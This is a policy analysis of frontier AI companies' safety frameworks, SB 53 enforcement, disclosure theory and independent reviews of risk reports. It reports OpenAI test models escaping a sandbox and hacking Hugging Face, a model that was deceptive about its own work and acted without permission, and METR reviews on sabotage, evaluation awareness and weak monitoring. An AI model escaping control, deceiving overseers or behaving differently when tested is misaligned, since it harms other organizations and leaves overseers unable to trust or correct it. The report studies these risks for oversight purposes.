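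OpenAI's two documents differ in what they count as a disaster. The voluntary Preparedness Framework sets the threshold at thousands of casualties or hundreds of billions of dollars in losses. The Frontier Governance Framework uses thresholds close to California's, so it also covers much smaller events. It includes harmful manipulation, such as using a model to interfere in an election, although OpenAI says its approach to that risk is still exploratory.

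OpenAI makes a stronger promise about the most dangerous models in its voluntary Preparedness Framework than in its compliance document. Both documents describe almost the same top level of biological capability, which the Preparedness Framework calls "Critical". OpenAI promises in the framework to halt development at that level, but its explicit promise in the compliance document is not to deploy a model while the remaining risk is unacceptable.

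This matters because OpenAI names the Frontier Governance Framework as its framework under SB 53, and the state can penalize a company for violating its framework. If OpenAI broke its promise to halt development, the state would have a harder case. It could argue that the Preparedness Framework counts too, since OpenAI says the two documents together describe its practices. It could also act if OpenAI had made a misleading statement about how it manages catastrophic risk, whichever document it appeared in. But breaking a sincere promise later doesn't make the original statement false.

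### How a legal duty changes incentives

The laws most clearly affect companies that would rather publish nothing. A large developer can no longer avoid criticism by having no framework, or drop its framework when a safeguard becomes expensive. Anthropic gave this as a reason for supporting SB 53. Bloomberg Government's *Anthropic’s Plan to Comply With State AI Law* (2025) quotes its argument that under the law companies can't quietly abandon their transparency commitments.

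Developers can still weaken their safety commitments openly. SB 53 requires a company to justify a change to its framework, but the new version doesn't have to be as strict as the old one. The act specifies which subjects a framework must address and mostly leaves developers to decide what to promise. For example, a framework must describe how the developer uses third parties to assess catastrophic risk. OpenAI's framework says that the company "may solicit and obtain input from external experts". Because OpenAI hasn't promised an outside review before every release, it doesn't risk a penalty when it skips one.

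A cautious lawyer would therefore advise a company to promise only what it is sure to deliver. That may make frameworks more accurate, but it discourages the ambitious goals that Karnofsky credits with speeding up Anthropic's work on safeguards. A second, voluntary document is a sensible response because it lets the company keep setting itself harder goals with less legal risk. But outsiders then have to work out which promises the state can enforce, and the value of the others depends on the company's record.

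The penalties are also small. A million dollars is 0.2% of the revenue threshold for a large company, and far less than a frontier developer could lose by delaying an important release. A company might still fear an investigation, bad publicity and its employees' disapproval. SB 53 strengthens the pressure from employees by protecting staff who work on critical safety risks if they report a violation or a serious danger to the attorney general.

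### Complaints and enforcement

In February 2026, a watchdog group called the Midas Project accused OpenAI of breaking SB 53 when it released GPT-5.3-Codex, a model for writing software. Fortune (2026) reports that the model had reached OpenAI's "High" threshold for cybersecurity. According to the Midas Project, OpenAI's Preparedness Framework required safeguards against misalignment for such a model, to prevent it from deceiving people, sabotaging safety research or hiding its abilities. The group said OpenAI didn't appear to have put these safeguards in place before the release.

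OpenAI replied that the group had misread the framework, though it conceded that the wording was "ambiguous". In its reading, a High rating for cybersecurity alone doesn't always require the extra safeguards. OpenAI said it had tried to make this clear in the safety report published with the model, the *GPT‑5.3‑Codex System Card* (2026).

The dispute shows a weakness in asking companies to follow rules they wrote themselves. If a rule is unclear, the company can choose the reading that suits it and plausibly say it acted in good faith. The Midas Project could complain, but only the attorney general could take OpenAI to court under SB 53. Three months later, OpenAI published the Frontier Governance Framework as its framework under the act. There is no evidence that the complaint prompted this, but a similar complaint today would also have to address the new document.

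A more serious event in July exposed a gap in the law. Two models that OpenAI was testing escaped from their sandbox, reached the internet and hacked Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. The state said the incident did not meet SB 53's threshold for reporting (Pho, 2026, *California’s first AI safety law didn’t cover the first rogue AI hacks*). OpenAI disclosed it anyway.

The act counts an event as a critical safety incident if it injures or kills someone in certain ways, or if a catastrophic risk leads to actual harm. It also counts a model deceiving its developer to get around controls, but only if the deception shows a materially greater catastrophic risk and did not happen in a test designed to provoke it. A model can therefore break into another company without its developer having to report it, as long as nobody is hurt and the damage is limited.

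In August, OpenAI asked California to close part of this gap. According to *OpenAI asks California to strengthen SB 53 after the hack* (Constantin, 2026), the company wanted developers to monitor models for serious incidents during training and evaluation. It proposed counting only conduct that could get past another organization's security and expose its confidential information. That definition would cover an attack like the one on Hugging Face, but not every way a model might escape control. In November, Ziosi and colleagues still listed better reporting of serious incidents among the improvements California needed to make.

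Officials can also use laws other than SB 53. In the *MultiState Letter to OpenAI re Hugging Face* (2026), sent in August, state attorneys general told OpenAI that it might have broken state and federal law, including consumer-protection law. California opened a formal investigation that month and served OpenAI with a subpoena on 29 September, according to the California Department of Justice's *As Part of Ongoing Investigation, Attorney General Bonta Serves Investigative Subpoena* (2026).

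California sued OpenAI in November. The California Department of Justice's *It’s the Golden State, not the Wild West* (2026) alleges that OpenAI misled and endangered the public by knowingly developing and testing advanced models without adequate safeguards and monitoring. The state still has to prove this. Whether OpenAI misled the public depends partly on what it told people, so its published safety documents could become evidence.

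### Could federal law override the states?

SB 53 does not apply where federal law overrides it or where it strictly conflicts with a developer's contract with a federal agency. Members of Congress have proposed replacing much of the state regime. In June 2026, Republican Representative Jay Obernolte and Democratic Representative Lori Trahan released a draft that would suspend state AI laws for three years (Roll Call, *Bipartisan AI draft proposes three-year preemption of state laws*, 2026). In September, Senate negotiators were working on a bill that would also override state laws, but would give AI companies a duty of care and let the government block unsafe models (Stan, *Senate AI bill would let Washington block unsafe models*, 2026). Either proposal could affect the duty to publish, and later drafts also deal with pacing.

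Anthropic wants Congress to keep state law in place unless it passes a federal system at least as strong as the company's proposals for catastrophic risk. Even then, Anthropic would have federal law override state law only for the tasks that the federal government takes on, such as testing models or licensing evaluators.

### Disclosure to investors

A company that sells shares to the public must also tell investors about important risks, which can lead it to disclose safety information that AI laws don't require. Anthropic disclosed in its amended S-1 prospectus, filed on 10 November 2026, that it had met the threshold in its Responsible Scaling Policy for AI-accelerated progress. It said it had based this on its overall rate of progress and what it expected from future models, rather than on what it had observed in current ones. The policy counts expected acceleration as well as observed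 acceleration.

The statement is more informative than the general warnings that fill much of a prospectus, because it applies a published test to the company's own situation. It also triggers the policy's rule requiring an outside review of heavily redacted risk reports.

SB 53 requires a developer to announce that it has crossed one of its own thresholds only when it reports on a model it is releasing. A developer may want to sound reassuring in a safety framework, but securities law gives it a reason to disclose important dangers in a prospectus, because investors can sue if it leaves one out. However, a prospectus is written for people deciding whether to buy shares, and a developer that stays private doesn't have to file one.

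## How much does a published plan tell outsiders about what a developer will do?

The new laws require large developers to publish frameworks but let them choose most of the promises. Anyone who wants to predict a developer's conduct therefore has to judge how far to trust its documents and what to infer from what they omit. Economists have studied a similar problem since the early 1980s, usually in markets where sellers know more about their products than buyers do.

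### When silence is bad news

The central result, which economists call unravelling, comes from two 1981 papers, Sanford Grossman's *The Informational Role of Warranties and Private Disclosure about Product Quality* and Paul Milgrom's *Good News and Bad News*. Both papers show that if sellers can prove their claims and disclosure is free, buyers treat silence as bad news, so nearly every seller discloses, including most of the bad ones.

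Suppose that many AI companies differ in how well they manage danger, with quality spread evenly from 0 to 100, and that customers value quality but can't see it. If every company stays silent, customers assume each one is average, at 50, so any company above 50 does better by publishing proof of its quality. Once those companies have published, customers know that a silent company is below 50 and put it at 25, so companies between 25 and 50 publish too. Customers then put the remaining silent companies at 12.5, and the process continues until every company above 0 has reason to publish. CLS Blue Sky Blog's *Silence is Safest* (2018) describes the same process starting with the best firm, which discloses first, followed by the second-best, which discloses so that nobody mistakes it for a worse firm.

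The argument assumes that buyers know the seller has the information and that sellers tell the truth. *Optimal disclosure decisions when there are penalties for nondisclosure* points out that the result depends on antifraud laws strong enough to keep sellers honest, and Glode et al. (2018) note that such models commonly assume buyers can verify a disclosure afterwards.

Test results come fairly close to meeting these conditions. A developer knows how its model scored, California can penalize a materially false statement about catastrophic risk, and outsiders can sometimes repeat a test once the model is on sale. If a system card gives results for cyberattacks but not biology, a reader has some reason to suspect an unfavorable result. Yet developers often omit safety information. University of Cambridge's *Most AI bots lack basic safety disclosures, study finds* reports that, in an index of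 AI agents (programs that carry out tasks for a user), those built into web browsers had the highest rate of missing safety information, at 64%. Perhaps their customers don't treat missing information as a bad sign, or perhaps the companies would rather look careless than pay for testing and publishing.

### When disclosure costs something

Robert Verrecchia added a cost of publishing in *Discretionary Disclosure* (1983). Publishing might, for instance, give a competitor useful information. If the cost is *c*, measured in the same units as quality, a company of quality *q* that publishes is worth *q* to customers but keeps only *q* − *c*.

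Companies above some cut-off *t* will publish and the rest will stay silent. Customers can't tell the silent companies apart, so they put all of them at the average, *t*/2. A company exactly at the cut-off must do equally well either way:

*t* − *c* = *t*/2, so *t* = 2*c*.

If disclosure costs 15, companies below 30 stay silent and customers judge them all to be at 15. A company at 28 is much better than that, but proving it would leave the company with only 13. A company at 5 gains from being grouped with better ones. If disclosure is free, the cut-off falls to 0 and the original result returns. If it costs 50 or more, no company publishes.

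The risks of disclosure for a frontier developer include helping attackers, helping rivals and providing material for lawsuits. These risks are probably high for details of how it protects model weights and low for a score on a standard test, so outsiders should worry more when it withholds the score.

In practice, outsiders don't know how much disclosure costs a particular company. *Random Disclosure Costs* (2026) models this cost, which is sometimes a benefit, as something only the company can observe. Outsiders' uncertainty about it can lead companies to disclose unfavourable news systematically, which the simple model would never predict. This may help explain why AI developers publish alarming findings about their own products. For example, a company that wants stricter laws, as Anthropic says it does, can benefit from evidence that its models are dangerous.

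What counts as good news is also unclear. *Silence is Safest* deals with firms that are uncertain what their audience wants, and AI developers write for several audiences. A high score on a hacking test may attract a customer but alarm a regulator. A developer that can't predict which reaction will matter more may prefer to say little.

### Why promises are harder to believe

Unlike a published test score, a promise concerns a decision that nobody has made yet. When OpenAI wrote in 2025 that it would halt development at its "Critical" threshold, readers had no way to check whether it would. OpenAI couldn't be certain either, because the people in charge might face different rivals, investors and evidence when they had to decide. Outsiders could judge OpenAI's promise of computing power to its alignment team, or Anthropic's commitment to pause, only by what each company did later.

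Unravelling can't separate careful developers from careless ones by their plans, because a careless company can copy a careful company's promises word for word at no cost in the short run.

Vincent Crawford and Joel Sobel analysed this kind of communication in *Strategic Information Transmission* (1982). In their model, one party knows something and can say anything about it without penalty, and the other can't check the claim before deciding what to do. Economists call such statements cheap talk. Crawford and Sobel found that cheap talk can still carry information if the two parties' interests overlap, but only in broad categories, which become fewer as their interests diverge.

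Suppose a model's danger is equally likely to be any number from 0 to 100, and only the developer knows the number. The government wants safeguards exactly as strict as the danger requires, while the developer wants them 10 points weaker. If the government believed precise figures, the developer would always understate the danger, so precise figures can't be credible, but a report of "low" or "high" can be.

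Let *a* be the boundary between the two. On hearing "low", the government sets safeguards at the middle of the lower range, *a*/2. On hearing "high", it sets them at (*a* + 100)/2. A developer whose model is exactly at the boundary wants safeguards of *a* − 10 and has to find the two responses equally unattractive. Its ideal must therefore lie halfway between them:

*a* − 10 = *a*/2 + 25, so *a* = 70.

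"Low" then covers everything from 0 to 70, and the government responds with safeguards of 35. "High" covers 70 to 100, and the government responds with safeguards of 85. With this much disagreement, no more than two categories can work. If the developer wanted safeguards 25 points weaker than the government did, the boundary would rise to 100, and the government would learn nothing from what the developer said.

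In this example, the government learns more from an admission of danger than from a reassurance, which covers a much wider range. OpenAI's "Critical" rating of Astra for cyberattacks is informative for the same reason, because it brought scrutiny and obligations that companies normally prefer to avoid. But such admissions are less informative if a developer also wants to look powerful, since a company seeking investment, or trying to persuade officials that its technology matters, may have reasons to exaggerate.

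Under this model, promises of good conduct are the least informative. A developer wants the public to trust it whether or not it intends to be careful, so it will promise to be careful either way.

### Signals that cost something

An outsider can learn more from an act that an insincere company would have too much to lose by imitating. Brundage argues in *Finding Ways to Credibly Signal the Benignness of AI Development and Deployment* that nearly everyone would gain from such signals. Developers want the public to trust them, governments want citizens to trust the systems they use, and competitors want to know that others are taking precautions, so they don't have to cut corners to keep up.

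*Decoding Intentions*, an October 2023 report by CSET, a policy research centre at Georgetown University, applied the idea to AI. CSET defines a costly signal as a statement or action for which the sender will pay a political, reputational or financial price if it backs down. It distinguishes four kinds:

- A party "ties its hands" with a public commitment that would be embarrassing to break, such as a promise to test its models.
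- It pays sunk costs at the start, for example by building large testing facilities.
- It pays installment costs in the future, as when it agrees to continuing verification.
- It pays reducible costs up front but may recover them, for example by investing in models whose workings are easier to interpret.

A safety framework is mainly a way for a developer to commit itself to future behavior. How much it tells outsiders depends on what happens to a developer that breaks it. If nobody notices, or customers don't mind, even a public promise tells outsiders little.

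CSET compared how OpenAI and Anthropic had released their language models. OpenAI published a system card with GPT-4 in March 2023. Researchers received it well, but CSET thought it had done less to convince people of OpenAI's wider commitment to safety, because ChatGPT had come out four months earlier. ChatGPT's success made competitors hurry, and Google created a "green lane" to speed up product reviews. Anthropic held back its chatbot Claude until another company had released something similarly capable. CSET read this as a costly signal, since Anthropic gave up an early lead that it couldn't recover.

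The delay is better evidence than the card because Anthropic lost something by it. But outsiders couldn't see all of Anthropic's reasons, and a young company might also delay a product because it isn't ready. The delay also didn't bind Anthropic afterwards. The critical essay *What could be more topical on the EAF* alleges that Anthropic's leaders gave early investors and staff the impression that it would release only "second-best" models. Anthropic later released Claude 3 Opus and other models that it described as at the frontier.

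Helen Toner, who co-wrote the report, sat on OpenAI's board when it appeared. According to The Decoder's *The reason for firing Sam Altman was to strengthen OpenAI*, Altman, the company's chief executive, criticized her for it. His objection suggests that developers care how outsiders compare them, which is one condition for a public promise to constrain them.

Developers have since sent larger signals by withholding models. In April 2026, Anthropic withheld Claude Mythos Preview from general release because of its skill at cyberattacks. University of Maryland's *The Deferral Trap* notes that Anthropic still published a 244-page system card, and gave selected technology companies access so that they could strengthen their defences first. In September, OpenAI cancelled the release of GPT-6.1 Astra, which it had planned for October. CBS News' *OpenAI holds off on releasing new model over safety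 concerns* (2026) reports that the model "didn't quite meet the bar". *OpenAI Scraps Release of New AI Model Over Safety Concerns* (Zeff, 2026) explains that it was more capable than its predecessors but more deceptive about what it had done, and that it went ahead with tasks without asking permission.

Both companies gave up sales, which a company that only wanted to look careful would have been reluctant to do. But they sacrificed less than it first appears. Anthropic still had partners using Mythos and got a great deal of publicity for the model's abilities. OpenAI would have been selling an assistant that sometimes misreported its own work, and customers might well have complained. The two decisions are good evidence that these companies will sometimes hold back a finished model, but weaker evidence of what either would do with a model that worked well for customers and endangered other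 people.

### How companies did on their White House promises

In July 2023, seven companies made eight voluntary commitments to the White House, the first large set of promises that outsiders could check. They covered areas including safety testing, the security of model weights and public reporting. Eight more companies joined that September, and Apple joined in July 2024.

Wang, Huang and colleagues (2025), in *Do AI Companies Make Good on Voluntary Commitments to the White House?*, scored all 16 companies. They turned the commitments into 30 yes-or-no items, using the original wording, and gave a company a point only if its own public documents, available by the end of 2024, showed that it had done what the item described. Two researchers scored every item separately and agreed on about 76%, and the whole team settled the rest.

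The average score was 53%. OpenAI came first with 83%, followed by Anthropic with 80%, Google with 77% and Microsoft with 73%. Apple came last with 13%. The six members of the Frontier Model Forum, an industry association for AI safety, averaged 74%, against 41% for the other ten companies.

All 16 companies described what their models could do, which Wang and colleagues attribute to market forces, but only five published safety evaluations. Disclosure theory would predict something like this if customers reward proof of ability and largely ignore missing safety tests.

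Scores were lowest for the security of model weights. Wang and colleagues give the average as 17% in their abstract and 22.9% in their results. The figures differ only because Palantir, a data-analysis company, gets no marks in the first and full marks in the second. But security is also the riskiest area to publish about, because a detailed description could help a thief, so the low scores are poor evidence that the companies' security was bad. Wang and colleagues reply that for each security item, at least one company had published enough to satisfy it, and that others could probably do the same.

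The same difficulty affects the whole study. A zero means that the researchers found no adequate public evidence, and only one of the eight commitments required companies to publish anything, so a company could have kept a promise privately and scored zero. But fourteen companies received full marks for labelling AI-generated audio and images, in many cases because they made no models that generate either. Wang and colleagues also could not tell whether the commitments had changed companies' behaviour.

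Some of the disagreements come from vague wording. Meta said it had kept its promise to share information by publishing material about its models' abilities and limits, but the researchers gave points only for sharing beyond what was already public. Salesforce cited its bug bounty, a programme that pays outsiders for finding security flaws, but didn't specify that it covered the company's AI systems. In Transformer's *AI companies are falling short on their promises to the White House*, the researcher Zach Stein-Perlman says he thinks most companies technically meet most of the commitments, but often weakly. For example, Google, Microsoft and Meta all run bug bounties that exclude jailbreaks.

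### Google's late report on Gemini 2.5 Pro

A promise to publish a safety report should be easier to check, because anyone can see whether the report exists. Google released Gemini 2.5 Pro in late March 2025 without one. According to Fortune's *Google Gemini 2.5 Pro missing model card* (2025), critics said this broke commitments Google had made to the White House and at an international summit.

*Google DeepMind's Broken Promises*, a timeline by the campaign group PauseAI, records that on 3 April the head of product for Gemini defended the lack of a model card by telling a reporter that the company considered the model "experimental". Anyone had been able to use the model free of charge since 25 March.

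A six-page model card followed on 16 April. Fortune's *Google Gemini 2.5 Pro model card published* reports that Google called the suggestion that it had broken its commitments "inaccurate" and said a fuller technical report would come once the final version was generally available. Kevin Bankston of the Center for Democracy and Technology, a think tank, called the documentation "meager" and found the delay worrying.

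In the opening paragraph of the original *Gemini 2.5 Pro Preview Model Card* (2025), Google also promised to regularly publish separate reports on dangerous capabilities, "including one coming soon". Google removed that sentence from the opening when it updated the card on 9 May. It published a longer report in late June, about three months after the public gained access to the model.

In August 2025, British lawmakers accused Google DeepMind of a breach of trust. Google replied that Gemini 2.5, like its other models, went through rigorous checks, including by Britain's AI Security Institute and other outside testers (Fortune, *British lawmakers accuse Google DeepMind of breach of trust*, 2025).

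The delay shows that a developer can avoid a deadline by choosing what to call a release, though not that Google skipped its tests or was hiding a bad result. Customers were using the model while they waited for information meant to help them judge whether it was safe.

Even a report published on time can be hard to use. Simula's *CAISS analysis of Anthropic's system card for Fable 5 and Mythos 5* found that the card reported declines in some areas of safety, such as resistance to malicious instructions hidden in the material a model reads, but gave them little prominence beneath a reassuring headline. The analysis found comparable declines in OpenAI's documentation for GPT-5.5.

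### Promises that outsiders could test in 2026

It is easiest to tell that a company has broken a promise when the promise is precise. xAI made an unusually precise one in August 2025, when it said it would not deploy a model that lied more than 50% of the time on MASK, a test of honesty. A week later, it released Grok Code Fast 1, which had lied 71.9% of the time. In *AI companies are testing the limits of their own safety commitments*, Gallagher reports xAI's explanation that the limit didn't apply because the model was meant for coding. Gallagher, who writes for the Midas Project, the watchdog that complained about GPT-5.3-Codex, responds that a dishonest model may be more dangerous when it acts on a user's behalf. A later xAI model, Grok 4.1 Thinking, was just under the limit at 49%.

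Google had promised to repeat its safety evaluations when an update brought "meaningful new capabilities or a material increase in performance". In February 2026, it updated Deep Think, a mode of Gemini 3 that spends longer on hard problems. The new version scored 84.6% on a test of abstract reasoning, compared with 31.1% for Gemini 3 Pro. When the Midas Project asked for new risk evaluations, Google said that the ones for Gemini 3 Pro applied, then added that it had run further evaluations and found the update safe. A week later, Google released Gemini 3.1 Pro with a separate model card. Gallagher suspects that the updated Deep Think was already running on that model, in which case Google had referred people to an older model's safety tests. But Gallagher infers this from the timing and the scores, and Google's account of the extra tests may be true.

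The most recent complaint concerns OpenAI's Frontier Governance Framework, which OpenAI names as its document for complying with California's law. Forlini (2026), in *OpenAI may have violated California's AI safety law with latest model releases*, reports that OpenAI committed in the framework to rating each new model from tier one to tier three on four kinds of risk. The Midas Project found no tiers in the system cards for the GPT-5.6 preview, GPT-5.6 or GPT-6 Astra, all released after OpenAI published the framework. OpenAI had rated the models under its older Preparedness Framework, which doesn't include an assessment of loss of control, one of the four risks.

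OpenAI says it is "confident" that it complies with the law, and describes the newer framework as explaining how the practices in the older one fit the legal requirements. OpenAI may have assigned the tiers without publishing them. The public can't tell whether it did, but California's attorney general could demand the records and find out.

An outsider must also know which promises are still in force. In *Silent Revision*, Zhu (2026) compared successive versions of seven developers' frameworks with the companies' own accounts of what they had changed. Where companies had published such accounts, 64% of the important changes to their commitments were missing from them or described only in general terms, including 30% that were missing entirely. Three quarters of the changes to existing commitments weakened, removed or relocated them, and companies were less likely to identify these changes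 clearly than those that strengthened a commitment. For example, OpenAI dropped a promise to "continue to enable external research and government access", leaving a discretionary clause about outside evaluation, and its twelve-item list of changes didn't mention this.

Zhu relied on Claude models for much of the classification, and no second person checked it independently. The models' classifications were least consistent on whether a company had announced a change fully or only in part, so the 64% is less certain than the 30%. Zhu also warns against assuming the omissions were deliberate, since people who summarize a revision may write about the parts they care about.

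Independent auditors could check promises that depend on private information. *Frontier AI Auditing* (Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues, 2026) proposes third-party assessment of developers' safety and security practices. An auditor with access to a company's records could find out whether OpenAI assigned its risk tiers, or when Google ran its tests on Deep Think. Gallagher supports independent checks but doubts they would be enough. She expects an auditor would probably find Anthropic in compliance with its Frontier Compliance Framework, because she thinks Anthropic wrote it to be easy to follow.

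## What have outside critics found in the plans, and do the plans change?

Watchdogs usually catch broken promises by comparing what a company wrote with what it later did, but critics can also test a plan's reasoning before the company acts on it. OpenAI's plan for alignment research, published in August 2022, led to an unusually full exchange. MIRI called for critiques that December and received long replies, and Jan Leike, who led alignment work at OpenAI, responded.

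### The argument over OpenAI's 2022 plan

OpenAI planned to eventually hand most alignment research to AI. It wanted a system that could make faster and better progress than people can and help align its own successor. It did not expect to find a method that would keep working however capable AI became. People would gradually move from doing the research to checking it, so the plan relied on research being much easier to check than to produce.

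One reader replied to Rob Bensinger's post with a list of the assumptions in OpenAI's plan, and objected most strongly to the plan's reliance on trial and error. OpenAI seemed to expect that alignment researchers would use each new model to work out how to align it, while other staff were already building the next one. That is safe only if no model does irreparable harm before the researchers finish, or if the company can delay the next model until they do. The reader saw no evidence that OpenAI could delay anything, and asked which of its procedures would allow it to.

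The same critic objected that OpenAI had no way to find out that it was wrong. The critic wanted the company to state its assumptions openly, publish predictions that could prove them false, and set up a system for checking the predictions and changing course.

OpenAI had raised one of the most serious problems itself. It conceded that even the least capable model that could help with alignment research might be too dangerous to use unless somebody had already aligned it. In that case, AI help would come too late. The critic gave OpenAI credit for admitting this, but complained that it hadn't explained how it would tell whether this was the case. OpenAI might keep building more capable models, hoping each time that the latest one could help.

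The critic also thought the goals were so vague that OpenAI had only a "meta-plan", which amounted to building an AI to make people smarter and then trying again. For example, OpenAI said that interpretability, the study of what happens inside a model, was important, but no step of the plan depended on it. The critic compared this to a mathematical proof that never uses one of the theorem's assumptions, which is usually a sign of an error. OpenAI also didn't explain what it would do with a very capable, aligned system. Another reader divided the plan into six steps and found that OpenAI had adequately described only the first, building the assistant.

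Some readers were less critical of the plan. One thought it could work if OpenAI learned to recognize danger and stopped before reaching it. Another expected AI assistance to make some alignment problems less likely, but objected to OpenAI treating that as a solution.

Leike thanked the critics, said he would be "very excited" to see more critiques, and pointed them to a longer defence he had written, though he didn't expect it to persuade most of them. In it, he argued that OpenAI needed only fairly narrow systems, as good as people at alignment research, and that these should be easier to align than systems much smarter than humans. He thought the evidence from language models was encouraging so far, but warned against too much optimism because AI wasn't yet smarter than people and the real problems hadn't appeared. He also accepted that a sudden jump in ability could make earlier lessons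 useless. He wrote that developers must always bear the burden of proving that a new system is sufficiently aligned.

This was a better answer to the critics who doubted that the approach could work than to those who asked what OpenAI would do if it failed. A burden of proof restrains a company only if someone decides whether the company has met it and can stop the work if it hasn't, and Leike didn't say who that would be.

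OpenAI made the plan more specific in July 2023. It formed a "Superalignment" team under Leike and Ilya Sutskever, OpenAI's chief scientist, and gave the team four years to solve the main technical problems of aligning AI much smarter than people, starting by building an automated researcher of roughly human ability. It promised the team a fifth of the computing power it had secured by then. Leike resigned in May 2024, and OpenAI dissolved the team. In resigning, he said that his team had struggled to get computing power and that safety had become a lower priority than products.

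The central idea lasted longer than the team, and one of the objections to it still holds. Critics had doubted that a company could reserve capable assistants for alignment research, and companies have not done so. According to a list of complaints about Anthropic discussed in *Anthropic Versus Anthropic* (Mowshowitz, 2026), Claude now leads 26% of the company's AI development tasks. In September 2026, OpenAI proposed that developers document their safety reasoning before they continue a training run, which resembles the procedure the critic had wanted. But the proposal came nearly four years after the 2022 critique, and after OpenAI's models had broken into another company. There is no evidence that the critique influenced it.

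### What the graders measure

Some critics grade many companies against the same list of criteria. The best-known example is the Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index* (2026), whose fourth edition came out in July. The institute is a nonprofit that campaigns to reduce large-scale risks, especially from AI. Its staff collected evidence on nine companies up to 3 June from public documents, press reports, outside test results and a 35-question survey that five of the companies answered. They sorted the evidence under 37 indicators in six areas. Seven experts, including the computer scientist Stuart Russell, then graded the areas they knew about, and the institute averaged their grades.

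| Company | Overall grade (score out of 4.3) | Previous grade, winter 2025 | Safety frameworks | Existential safety |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | C+ (2.66) | C+ | B- | D+ |
| OpenAI | C (2.28) | C+ | C+ | D+ |
| Google DeepMind | C (2.01) | C | C | D |
| Meta | D+ (1.32) | D | C- | F |
| Z.ai | D- (0.88) | D | D- | F |
| Alibaba Cloud | D- (0.87) | D- | D- | F |
| xAI | F (0.65) | D | D | F |
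| DeepSeek | F (0.47) | D | F | F |
| Mistral | F (0.33) | Not graded | F | F |

Every company did badly on "existential safety", which covers how well a company has prepared for AI that matches or exceeds human abilities. Panelists called the companies' efforts "entirely inadequate". They were also unhappy that Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Meta had weakened or dropped promises to pause unilaterally.

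Small changes in the letter grades mean little. OpenAI lost its C+ by falling 0.02 points short of the 2.3 cutoff. The Future of Life Institute also added two indicators, on companies' response to serious incidents and on military use of AI, so a company could score lower without having become less careful. Larger changes in rank are more informative. Meta rose from sixth place to fourth, and the institute highlighted Meta's more detailed framework. xAI fell from fourth to seventh, and the institute found no evidence that it had a meaningful safety team.

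xAI also failed to return the survey, for the first time since the first edition. That probably lowered its grade directly, because answering the survey is one of the 37 indicators. Another is whether a company has endorsed a 2025 statement, organized by the institute, that called for a ban on developing superintelligence. A company can disagree with the institute about that policy and still test its models well, so the index partly measures agreement with the people who run it.

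SaferAI, a risk-management nonprofit, looks only at the frameworks. Its paper *Evaluating AI Companies' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (2025) scored twelve of them against 65 criteria based on practice in industries where accidents can kill people. The scores ranged from 8% to 35%. A company that copied the best existing practice on every criterion would still have scored only 52%, because nearly every framework lacked some things that are routine in those industries, such as stating in numbers how much risk is acceptable.

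The graders broadly agree that Anthropic and OpenAI are ahead. SaferAI's July 2025 ratings put Anthropic first with 35% and OpenAI second with 33%, the same order as the institute's. Wang and colleagues, who scored companies on their White House promises, put OpenAI slightly ahead of Anthropic. The graders agree less about lower-ranked companies. SaferAI gave Meta 22% and Google DeepMind 20%, while the institute's panel preferred Google's framework to Meta's, although both companies had revised their frameworks between the two assessments.

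This agreement is weaker evidence than it seems, because the graders share material. For its section on frameworks, the institute used SaferAI's indicators and drew on SaferAI's evidence, and its own panel did only the scoring. Panel members could also weigh the indicators as they liked, and the institute keeps their individual grades confidential, so outsiders can't see how much the members disagreed.

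SaferAI says that it assesses only companies' documents. The institute also tries to assess their conduct. For instance, it counts only safety tests that companies have carried out, not those they have promised. However, it learns about most of those tests from the companies, and it acknowledges that it has to assume their official reports are truthful. It doesn't try to grade the security of model weights because companies disclose too little about it.

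The grades for frameworks show that a company's documents can have little connection to its conduct. Z.ai and Alibaba Cloud have published no framework and got a D-, which the institute attributes largely to Chinese regulation. xAI's grade was only slightly higher, a D, although it has published a framework. Panelists thought xAI's thresholds had little force because nothing in its procedures tied crossing one to a decision about releasing a model.

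### What METR found with inside access

A grader who works from public documents can't know what a company left out, but METR has read some of what Anthropic left out of its risk assessments. METR's *Review of the Anthropic Summer 2025 Pilot Sabotage Risk Report* (2025) considers whether Claude Opus 4 and 4.1 might sabotage the work people give them in ways that lead to a catastrophe. Anthropic called the risk "very low but not negligible". METR read the drafts with and without redactions, and agreed.

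In March 2026, METR (2026) reviewed a similar report on Claude Opus 4.6. This time METR read five passages that Anthropic had removed from the public version, and Anthropic answered more than two dozen of METR's questions. METR and Anthropic disagreed mainly about evaluation awareness, which is a model's ability to recognize a test. If a model behaves well because it knows it is being tested, its results are poor evidence of how it will behave in actual use.

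METR was harsher in May. Anthropic had argued in its February risk report that there was very little risk of catastrophe from its models automating research. METR's *Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section in the Anthropic Risk Report* concluded that Anthropic had not adequately supported this claim. METR said that a reader who had only Anthropic's argument would have no good reason to be confident that the risk was very low, though it did not say that the risk was high.

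Anthropic's August report makes a more elaborate argument about misalignment. Besides doubting that its models have strong covert capabilities, Anthropic claims that they are very unlikely to have severe and pervasive misalignment that it doesn't know about. It bases this claim on its experience with earlier models, its experiments with training deliberately designed to go wrong, how it trained these models, and its alignment tests. It also argues that its safeguards would probably prevent a catastrophe if some kinds of misalignment did occur.

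Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026) gave METR's assessment in October, in *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*. Their best guess was that the risk was low, as Anthropic said, but mainly because the models weren't capable enough to cause a catastrophe. They gave less weight to the safeguards and alignment training. They called the report "far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment" and doubted that Anthropic's methods would have detected a higher risk.

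The conclusion therefore depends mostly on what the models can't do, and that support will weaken as the models improve. A company could publish the same conclusion for several generations of models while the reasons for believing it disappeared.

Jurkovic and colleagues worked only from the internal version of the report and called their review relatively lightweight. That version contained examples that Anthropic had withheld from the public one, and these led METR to think that the company's monitoring, one of the main safeguards, was weaker than the public evidence suggested.

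METR had much more access for its next review, which was part of a larger study of how fast Anthropic's research was accelerating. In *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), published on 5 November, METR agreed that the models Anthropic had in mid-July posed a low risk of catastrophe. But it thought they might already have crossed the company's early warning threshold, and that Anthropic had understated the acceleration.

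The dispute is about a small difference between two versions of the August report. In the public version, Anthropic wrote that AI had sped up its research considerably but had not yet doubled its pace. *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) reports that the company was less certain in the private version. Its central estimate was a speedup factor of just under two, which it thought was more likely to be too high than too low, but it also wrote that the true figure could plausibly be above two. METR calculated from numbers in the private report that one of Anthropic's main indicators implied a factor of 1.97. It thought "roughly two" would have been more informative than "less than two".

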